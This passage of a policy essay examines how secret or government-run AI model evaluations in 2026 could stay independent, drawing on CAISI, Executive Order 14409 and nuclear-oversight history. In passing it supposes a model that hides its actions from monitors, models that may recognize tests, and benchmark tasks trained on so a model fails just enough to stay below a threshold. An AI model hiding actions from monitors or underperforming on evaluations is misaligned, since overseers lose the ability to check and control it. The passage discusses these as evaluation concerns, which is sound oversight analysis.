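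NSA staff had briefed the panel on the LEAF, and Brickell and colleagues warned that the cipher's security depended on the whole system. But they left the rest of the system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. The case shows how easily a favorable report on one component can reassure people about a system that nobody outside has fully examined. It doesn't show that cleared experts are bad at finding faults, since the panel might well have found this one with more time.

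A similar report on a secret AI model might correctly say that its weights contain no backdoor, but leave out the software the model uses to send emails or run code. A secret program could reduce the risk of such an omission by giving someone like Blaze a finished device without telling them where to look.

### Secrecy and safety at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, need-to-know rules created a danger that was hard to see, both for people who knew the secret and for people who didn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, described it in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The lecture is one participant's recollection some thirty years later, so the details may have changed with retelling.

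The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating the kind of uranium needed for the bomb. According to Feynman, most workers there didn't know what they were making. Senior people knew it was uranium but not exactly how the bomb worked. When another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, visited the plant, he saw workers moving containers of uranium dissolved in water and realized they planned to handle the enriched material the same way.

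The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never gather that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split this kind of uranium far more readily, so a much smaller quantity in water could start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby, even without a bomb-like explosion. The people who ran the plant didn't understand this danger, and the physicists at Los Alamos, who did, didn't know how the plant stored its uranium.

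Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. The Army could have given the plant safety rules without the physics behind them, but Feynman thought the staff couldn't follow the rules reliably unless they understood the reasons for them. On Robert Oppenheimer's advice, he told the officers that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless it could tell the staff how the process worked. The officer in charge agreed. Once the engineers knew about slow neutrons, they could redesign the plant themselves.

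A secret AI program could make the same mistake with the biology team and the logs. More testing by the biologists might not help, just as more careful weighing at Oak Ridge wouldn't have revealed that water slows neutrons. Segrè noticed the problem because he understood the physics and could walk around the plant.

### One team with access to everything

The program could give one team access to every compartment. That team could read the training records, question the model, study its internals and see all the other teams' findings. It could have connected the biology result with the logs and followed up the remark about training agents to cooperate. It could also tell the other teams what to look for without revealing the source. For instance, it could ask the biologists to repeat their test in a way the model was less likely to recognize.

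Each cleared evaluator would be an extremely valuable target for spies. Suppose each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something serious in a given year. With 40 evaluators, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Dividing them into five compartments of eight wouldn't change that chance, but one leak could then expose only a fifth of the secrets instead of all of them.

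With a team of ten, the annual chance of a leak falls to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but a smaller team is in fact less likely to leak. It is also more likely to miss something, since it might include only one biologist and nobody who speaks Tamil.

Los Alamos shows how serious the risk can be. Oppenheimer let scientists there discuss problems across divisions, and this openness helped them build the bomb. But one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, had been cleared and was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

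A secret AI program could limit what a spy like Klaus Fuchs could take. With the de facto white-box access that Tlaie and Farrell describe, all ten team members could examine the weights on monitored terminals without being able to copy them. They would still remember what they had learned, and a clever training method might be short enough to memorize. The program could withhold a few such methods and show the team everything else, provided it told the team that something was missing and roughly what it concerned.

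## Government testing of unreleased models in 2026

CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department that examines companies' models before public release, is the closest thing the United States has to a cleared testing team. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) reports that it replaced the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That autumn CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

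The center already works partly like a secret program. Government staff test models that few people outside the developer have seen, sometimes in classified settings, and they have stopped publishing what they find. But private companies own these models and release most of them later, so the public can eventually look for problems the government missed.

### What the developers agreed to

Five developers have testing arrangements with the center. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, which the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is still the fullest official description of how the testing works.

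Before releasing a model, a company may give CAISI access to it, often in a version with some or all safeguards removed. CAISI's staff then measure the abilities that matter most for national security.

Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government that CAISI convenes to work on the national security risks of AI. This helps CAISI, which is small and has no weapons scientists or intelligence officers of its own. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the question itself is sensitive. For example, an official who wants to know whether a model can find a particular weakness in a military network can't describe that weakness to a commercial chatbot.

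CAISI can test the model again after its release. The agreements are meant to encourage what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to change.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a center with just over 20 staff, but the count seems to include tests done after release, and several evaluations may have examined the same model. The announcement doesn't include findings or the length of a typical evaluation, and it doesn't mention access to weights, training records or incident logs. CAISI's testers may therefore see more than customers do, but much less than METR saw at OpenAI.

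At least one agency besides CAISI was interested in unreleased models. Expansión, drawing on the news agency AFP, cited American media reports that the NSA had obtained access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos and was testing it. A month later, the president gave the NSA a formal role.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It mostly concerns the defense of government and private computer systems, but its third section sets up a process for reviewing new models. It gave officials 60 days to do two things.

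First, officials had to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models by their scores. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

Under the order, the director of the NSA makes this determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Read strictly, the sentence lets the NSA director choose the threshold but doesn't make clear who applies it to each model. In practice, the agency that sets the threshold will probably also have the most influence over how it is applied.

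The order doesn't name CAISI. The three lead departments must consult several officials about the whole process, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The NSA director consults a shorter list of people about the threshold, and that list includes no Commerce officials.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before any trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

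The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. It is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The order does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming on the last day.

Even the full 30-day period is short. If all of CAISI's roughly 20 staff worked only on one model during that time, they would put in about 3,360 hours (20 people × 21 working days × 8 hours). Participants in Anthropic's open demonstration spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a single defense, its classifiers, in one week. The NSA has far more staff than CAISI and could add many hours, but nobody outside the government knows how many people it assigns to this work.

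The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers wouldn't be covered. CAISI's own agreements are broader, since they apply to national security in general, but neither arrangement is aimed at faults like the flattery that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o.

Outside researchers have a small role in the process. The order lets officials share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't define "appropriate". The government must also accept nondisclosure terms and protect the developer's intellectual property. A tester could therefore be unable to discuss a finding because it is classified, a trade secret, or both.

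The order states that it doesn't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days later the Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that no administration had ever used this power to control access to an AI model. Having seen what could happen outside the voluntary process, a company may well find it prudent to volunteer.

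### What stayed secret after August

The 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was finished, but it didn't release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. An unnamed official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

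The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that participants were not required to release results or even acknowledge taking part.

| | What the public knows | What the government has kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | It exists, and the NSA director has the main say | The tasks, the scores and the threshold |
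| Voluntary framework | The outline in the executive order | The text and the terms for developers |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Their names and how officials select them |
| Legal basis | The executive order | Which statute, if any, supports the reviews |
| CAISSI's evaluations | More than 40 by May 2026 | Its reports since June |

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that some aspects of the evaluations need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This is a good reason to withhold the benchmark. If its tasks became public, a developer could train a model on them to get a high score that didn't reflect its abilities, or train it to fail just enough of them to stay below the threshold. The tasks might also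 reveal which weaknesses in computer systems worry the NSA most.

Knowing the rules of the process, such as how many days the testers get or how a company becomes a trusted partner, wouldn't help anyone cheat on the benchmark or attack a network, so these risks are a weaker reason to withhold the rules. Protect Democracy asked only for this kind of information, and its complaint explicitly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

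The nonprofit argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. A company that officials exclude from early access can't find out why, or what its competitors are getting. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, a case page for the nonprofit, Allen (2026) adds that the administration has played companies off against one another and retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology, so the public shouldn't simply trust it to be fair. These are one side's allegations, and secret rules can still be sensible. But if officials did favor certain companies, it would be very hard to notice under the present arrangements.

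The complaint is also about safety. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face within about six weeks. Independent evaluators could then start working on the problem, but they can't tell whether the government's framework tests for it. They may be repeating work the NSA has already done, or assuming the NSA is doing work that nobody has started.

### The lawsuit and the records

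Protect Democracy asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and lists the grounds for refusing them. It received none, and on September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that issued the Fable directive.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first release, which came quickly and consisted of 132 almost entirely grayed-out pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The pages revealed little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead counsel, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people were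 "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that more openness could prevent.

In September the two sides agreed on producing the documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, set up under another part of the order, where companies and agencies share and fix software vulnerabilities.

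On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that officials declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a little-known website of the letter and the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page:

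- The framework is seven pages long, dated July 31, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, is the only record that the government offered on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are 46 pages of correspondence, almost all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

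The index mentions no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The earliest of the emails dates from June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials had begun deciding who could use a model before they had settled the rules. That fits the Mythos 5 case, in which the government first restored access only for partners it had approved.

The government said it withheld the names partly because it had drawn them from the companies' confidential customer lists. So trusted partners appear to be mostly customers who want to use the model, for example to find flaws in their own systems. Some will surely notice faults in the model too, as Amazon did. But the order doesn't require them to look for any, and a bank that is busy fixing its software may have no staff to spare for testing the model with unusual questions.

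The government's grounds for withholding the framework itself are puzzling. It relied partly on Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects properly classified information, and claimed in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But in August an official had called the same framework unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking loosely and parts of it were already classified. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds, so a judge may still reject them.

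### How the center stopped publishing

In April 2026, before the order, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. At about the same time, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage the center.

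CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times from the week after Trump signed the order, reports that Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop while the government put the order into effect. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the order was complete.

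Part of the dispute was about who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the evaluations to give more weight to security. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. White House advisers including the investor David Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing, whoever did it, would slow down new products.

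Most of this account comes from unnamed people, some of whom had a stake in the outcome. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Security may also have been a sincere motive. After Mythos showed how well a model could hack, a public report on the next such model began to look more sensitive than one on an ordinary chatbot.

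The stated reason for stopping the reports no longer applied after August 3, when the administration declared the framework finished. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and three months later they still hadn't resumed.

The center lost another director in July. Chris Fall resigned after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

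On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about what a company might pay a single leading AI researcher (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials, who asked not to be named, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

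Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a tester with access to the president's advisers may find it easier to get a dangerous model delayed but harder to tell anyone else about the danger.

When they met with the administration on December 3, the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord also agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have promised to hire outside auditors, who may prove useful but will work for the companies they audit. Hiring them doesn't restore the government's reports.

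### Britain kept publishing

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published results from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. In September it published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the release.

These reports were useful to outsiders. A hospital's security chief who reads that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one can bring forward a software upgrade, even if she will never use the model herself. A researcher can ask whether the test was realistic. Neither needs to know how the model carried out an attack, so a testing body can report how often a model succeeded and leave out the method.

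The British example also weakens the case for keeping American test results secret. If an ally publishes results on models from the same American companies, foreign governments can already learn roughly how capable those models are and that they are dangerous in the wrong hands. Withholding CAISI's reports then protects only what the American tests found and the British ones did not, perhaps through classified work.

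Money may explain some of the difference. The AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Writing a report that outsiders can understand, and checking that it gives nothing dangerous away, takes time that CAISI's 20 staff might prefer to spend on testing. However, CAISI published before June 2026, so its size can't be the main reason it stopped.

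A secret American program couldn't count on Britain to provide the missing outside scrutiny. UK AISI has been able to test American models because it got access to them before release. A government project could invite British testers, who would add much-needed variety, but the US government would probably insist on deciding what they published.

### A second look after release

Under the 2026 arrangements, companies have repeatedly given government testers their most valuable models, with the safeguards off, before putting them on sale. This addresses one doubt about cleared testing, because if private firms with secrets to protect can do this, a government could do it with its own model. It wouldn't have to negotiate for access, and it could give testers much more than 30 days.

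The quality of the government's testing is much harder to judge. Before Fable 5 launched, the testers either missed Amazon's method of bypassing the model's safeguards or didn't think it worth reporting. This is a good reason to have a second, separate group of testers.

Because most of the models are later released, CAISI could measure its own performance by comparing the faults its testers found with those the public finds. Suppose its testers find 30 faults in a model, the developer fixes none of them, and the public later finds 40, including 12 the testers had already found. The testers had found 12 of the public's 40 faults, or 30%. If the two groups searched independently, the testers probably found about 30% of all the faults, which gives an estimated total of 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. Together the two groups found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 that nobody has found.

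Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method has weaknesses here. Cleared testers and the public are both likely to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the testers look more thorough than they are. If the government looks mainly for hacking ability while the public mostly notices bad advice, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. Developers also fix some faults before release, so the comparison should leave those out. But even a rough count, sorted by type of fault, would show what kinds of problem cleared testers tend to miss.

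Outsiders can't compare the problems government testers found before a model's release with those the public found afterward while the government's results stay secret. CAISI's staff could do so privately, but nothing suggests that they have. A fully secret program couldn't make this comparison at all, because the public would never see the model. The best chance to learn how much a cleared team misses is to test such a team now, on models that companies are about to release.

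The government has also kept more secret than the order required. The order classified only the benchmark, but within five months the government was also withholding the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and CAISSI's reports, all of which concern commercial products that customers can buy or soon will. A secret program could still publish its evaluators' names and working terms, but the officials who ran the 2026 reviews did not publish the equivalent information, even though it was easier for them to do so.

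## Independence when evaluators share the program's mission

Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official who sees AI that way has good reasons to want both faults found and the next model soon. CAISSI's staff, who now partly answer to the White House, work for such officials, and in a secret program every evaluator would.

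### What an evaluator can lose

Suppose the computer scientist, now cleared, finds that the secret model sometimes hides its actions from the people monitoring it. Whether she reports this plainly depends partly on her character, which nobody can check in advance, but an outsider could verify several things about her position.

If the program's own budget pays for the evaluation team, the director whose schedule the team could delay also decides how many evaluators to fund next year. Money from another agency, or a separate line in a spending law, is safer, although Congress has to keep renewing it.

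An evaluator's independence also depends on who decides what she may examine. Even with a secure salary, she would be as limited as METR was at OpenAI if a manager could rule that her finding belonged to another team. A written right to add questions would help.

The program's director can suppress the evaluators' report if he is the only one who receives it. Sending the same text to someone outside the program on the same day prevents this, and the director knows that when he decides how to respond.

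The hardest problem to fix is that an evaluator may depend on the program for her next job. Few employers can judge someone whose recent work is secret, and most of those who can are the program, its contractors and the national laboratories. A guaranteed post at her old university would make her less dependent on them. Barring her from joining the program for some years afterward would also reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would deter some of the few qualified people.

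### Taking away a clearance

A director may be able to remove an evaluator without firing her, by having her clearance revoked. Without a clearance she can't enter the building, and she can't easily get another job that requires one. Officials normally have to give written reasons and let her appeal. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a clearance decision, and judges have mostly declined to review such decisions since. Removing her from a compartment is easier, because an official can decide that she no longer needs the information.

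The best-known case involved Robert Oppenheimer. After World War II he led the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons program. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his clearance in December 1953, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations. A review panel found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed with the panel on June 29, 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

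Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers during the war, so the case against him wasn't only a pretext. But other advisers could see that they might lose their own clearances if they disagreed. In 2022 the Energy Secretary vacated the decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules.

A program could protect its evaluators by letting a different agency decide on their clearances. It could also require officials to notify Congress whenever they suspend a clearance, and to include the evaluator's unfinished findings with the notice.

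### Wanting the program to succeed

Even if the computer scientist has a long fixed term, outside pay, a secure clearance and no shares in any AI company, she may believe that China is only months behind and that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. People who accept years of secrecy for a national project are probably more likely than other researchers to think so.

Suppose an evaluator finds a fault that has probability p of being serious. Let H be the harm if the program goes ahead with a serious fault, and D the harm from pausing to investigate. It makes sense for her to ask for a pause when p is greater than D/H. If she puts H at 100 and D at 5, she will ask whenever p is above 5%. If she thinks delay helps a dangerous rival, she might put D at 30 and ask only when p is above 30%.

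Two evaluators who both think a fault has a 20% chance of being serious could write very different reports. One might call for a halt, while the other might mention a minor concern late in the report. Neither would be dishonest, and a financial disclosure form wouldn't reveal the difference between them.

The program could ask evaluators only for p and the evidence behind it, and leave D and H to someone else. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a separate risk-monitoring team for this purpose. This helps, but evaluators who badly want a project to continue may also convince themselves that p is lower than it is, and those who think the project should never have started may convince themselves that it is higher. Recruiting both kinds of evaluators, and having them write down their estimates before they talk to one another, would at least make the disagreement visible.

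### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the reactors, while continuing to make weapons. In 1956 its committee of reactor safety advisers concluded that too little was known to be sure that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission withheld this advice from the public and approved construction. After the dispute became public, Congress made the committee permanent by law and required it to publish its reports on reactor licenses.

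Fermi 1 partly melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant. Nobody was hurt. The accident showed that the advisers' general caution had been sensible, though it didn't prove that they had foreseen that particular danger.

A larger dispute concerned the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the water failed to reach the simulated core. The commission adopted interim safety standards anyway. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own staff and laboratories said they doubted the standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside group, had gathered many of their doubts and questioned witnesses about them. The commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973. Insiders had found the problem, but they needed public hearings and a persistent outside opponent to get much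 done about it.

On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the AEC the following January. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and safety of civilian reactors. Another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and weapons production. The weapons plants, the part of the AEC that most resembled a secret AI program, continued to regulate their own safety.

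Even a separate regulator can come to depend on the agencies it split from. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* describes a May 2026 hearing at which Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said the commission would use Energy Department test data instead of repeating the tests. He promised a rigorous review but didn't directly answer questions about how his staff would check the data. Reusing good data is reasonable, but someone has to be able to judge its quality, and the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

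### The nuclear safety board and the 2018 order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 as an outside reviewer for the nuclear weapons plants. According to a Library of Congress history cited in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), production had come before safety because nuclear deterrence was urgent. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that the Energy Department could make that trade-off alone.

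The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats, and in 2025 it had a staff of about 110. It can't fine anyone or close a plant. The Energy Secretary can reject its recommendations, but the board can require him to report on a problem. Some of its inspectors work full-time at the sites, and the board publishes their weekly reports despite the secrecy of the work, even at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble nuclear warheads.

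Many of the problems the board catches are assumptions that nobody at the site had questioned. At Los Alamos, the contractor hadn't analyzed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material went off a steep cliff. Designers of a plutonium plant at Savannah River assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. In fiscal year 2024, the board sent the department 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues, ten of which required a reply.

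The board can't make the department act quickly, though. It also oversees an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists combine plutonium with explosives, in amounts that can't sustain a chain reaction. Geologists have known since at least 1989 that faults run through the site. The board pointed out in 2024 that nobody had determined whether the faults could move in an earthquake. The department replied that it was developing plans to investigate, but Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) reports that the board had still seen no substantive action.

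The most direct attack on the board's independence came from the department it oversees. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had become a regulator in all but name. The following spring the department wrote a new order on how its staff should deal with the board, and showed the board a draft 18 days before issuing it on May 14, 2018. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compared this document, Order 140.1, with the law that had created the board and found that it:

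- dropped the words that let the board decide what information it needed
- allowed the department to withhold drafts and internal deliberations
- exempted facilities where an accident would have only local effects
- defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) objected that the law let the board, not the Department of Energy, decide what the board oversaw. Its staff estimated that the order could restrict the board to 29% of the department's defense nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018).

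At Pantex, officials barred staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) from the closed discussions in which experts judged whether work on warheads was safe. The staff had attended such meetings for about 25 years. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) reports that board member Joyce Connery complained that officials at a site she didn't name had shut staff out of certain meetings "two times in a row".

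In December 2019, Congress confirmed that the board's work covered employees and gave the board "prompt and unfettered access". It also required the board and the department to tell Congress every six months about any written request that the Energy Secretary had refused. The department replaced its order in June 2020.

The Energy Secretary can still refuse information to anyone he hasn't cleared or who doesn't need it for their duties. The board read this as a rule about individuals, but some of the department's lawyers thought it might allow broader refusals than the ordinary need-to-know rule. GAO feared that the disagreement could limit the board's access, and the board and the department have since signed an agreement on how to work together. But the department under review still decides which of its reviewers get clearances.

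The 2019 law also stopped most board members from staying on after their terms ended, even if nobody had replaced them. Connery retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of the three needed for a quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman's term ended on October 18. That left only Patricia Lee. In November the DNFSB Office of Inspector General (2025) noted that the Senate had received no nominations.

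The Spokesman-Review warned that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Its staff kept working. Shetty (2025) writes in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board had sent the department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium facility that October. In a letter Lee signed in April 2026, the board told the Energy Secretary that its oversight had continued during a lapse in government funding, when most federal nuclear weapons staff were on furlough (DNFSB, 2026). A president can greatly weaken an inconvenient board without dismissing anyone, by leaving its seats empty.

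### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and while an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York was failing its tests. The military services run most tests of their own weapons, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat, which meeting its technical specifications doesn't guarantee.

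The services have not welcomed the office's reports. They described unreliable launching and landing equipment on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, and headaches, eyestrain and nausea among soldiers who wore the Army's augmented-reality goggles. The director works for the same department as the people who buy these weapons and presumably shares their goal of winning wars. The office still reported the faults, probably because the law gave it access to the tests and let it report directly to Congress.

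On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts could speed things up, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

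Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they start from different staffing totals. Military Times counted 94 staff and a reduction of just over half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO figures showing that the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and was cut to 30. Going from 106 civilians to 30 is a reduction of about 72%.

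The number of weapons programs under its oversight also fell, from 265 to 173. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, since Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. Each civilian's average workload still grew, from about 2.5 programs (265 ÷ 106) to about 5.8 (173 ÷ 30).

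GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the officers who review individual weapons said they now had more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. They also had less workspace secured for classified material. Their office lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped them deal with generals and admirals on more equal terms. It also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which managed the data, had stopped.

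Members of Congress complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts and that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. The signatories openly opposed the reorganization, but they took most of their evidence from GAO. The defense secretary had removed most of the people who did the testing office's work, even though the law still required an independent tester and a public report.

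### The case for FFRDCs

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a way to make the 2026 reviews more independent. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director both helps write the secret benchmark and decides which models cross its threshold, so nobody outside could catch the mistake if the NSA delayed a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

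Liu would have the Defense Department assign the tests to federally funded research and development centers that already do classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and those run by MITRE and IDA. The agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give the center access to its model. The center would test the model on an isolated network and send the Defense Department a classified report on whether it exceeded each threshold, fell short or produced inconclusive results. The NSA director would make the final decision.

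The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the proposal, estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million. Under the proposal, 20 to 30 testers would complete an expected 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each model would get roughly one person-year of work. Fitting that into the order's 30 days would take about 12 people working full-time on one model.

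Liu argues that these centers "hold no stake" in the result, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and AI companies can't control their income. That is an advantage over an auditor the developer hires. The government's security program for cloud services, on which the proposal is modeled, lacks this advantage because cloud companies normally pay their assessors.

But the Defense Department would pay for the work, assign it and receive the report, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Liu acknowledges that the centers aren't perfectly insulated but argues that they would still be better than the present arrangement. That seems right for a commercial model. A center would embarrass its sponsor only slightly by telling the NSA that the agency had misjudged a company's model. The center would have much more to fear if the Defense Department had spent tens of billions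 of dollars building the model itself.

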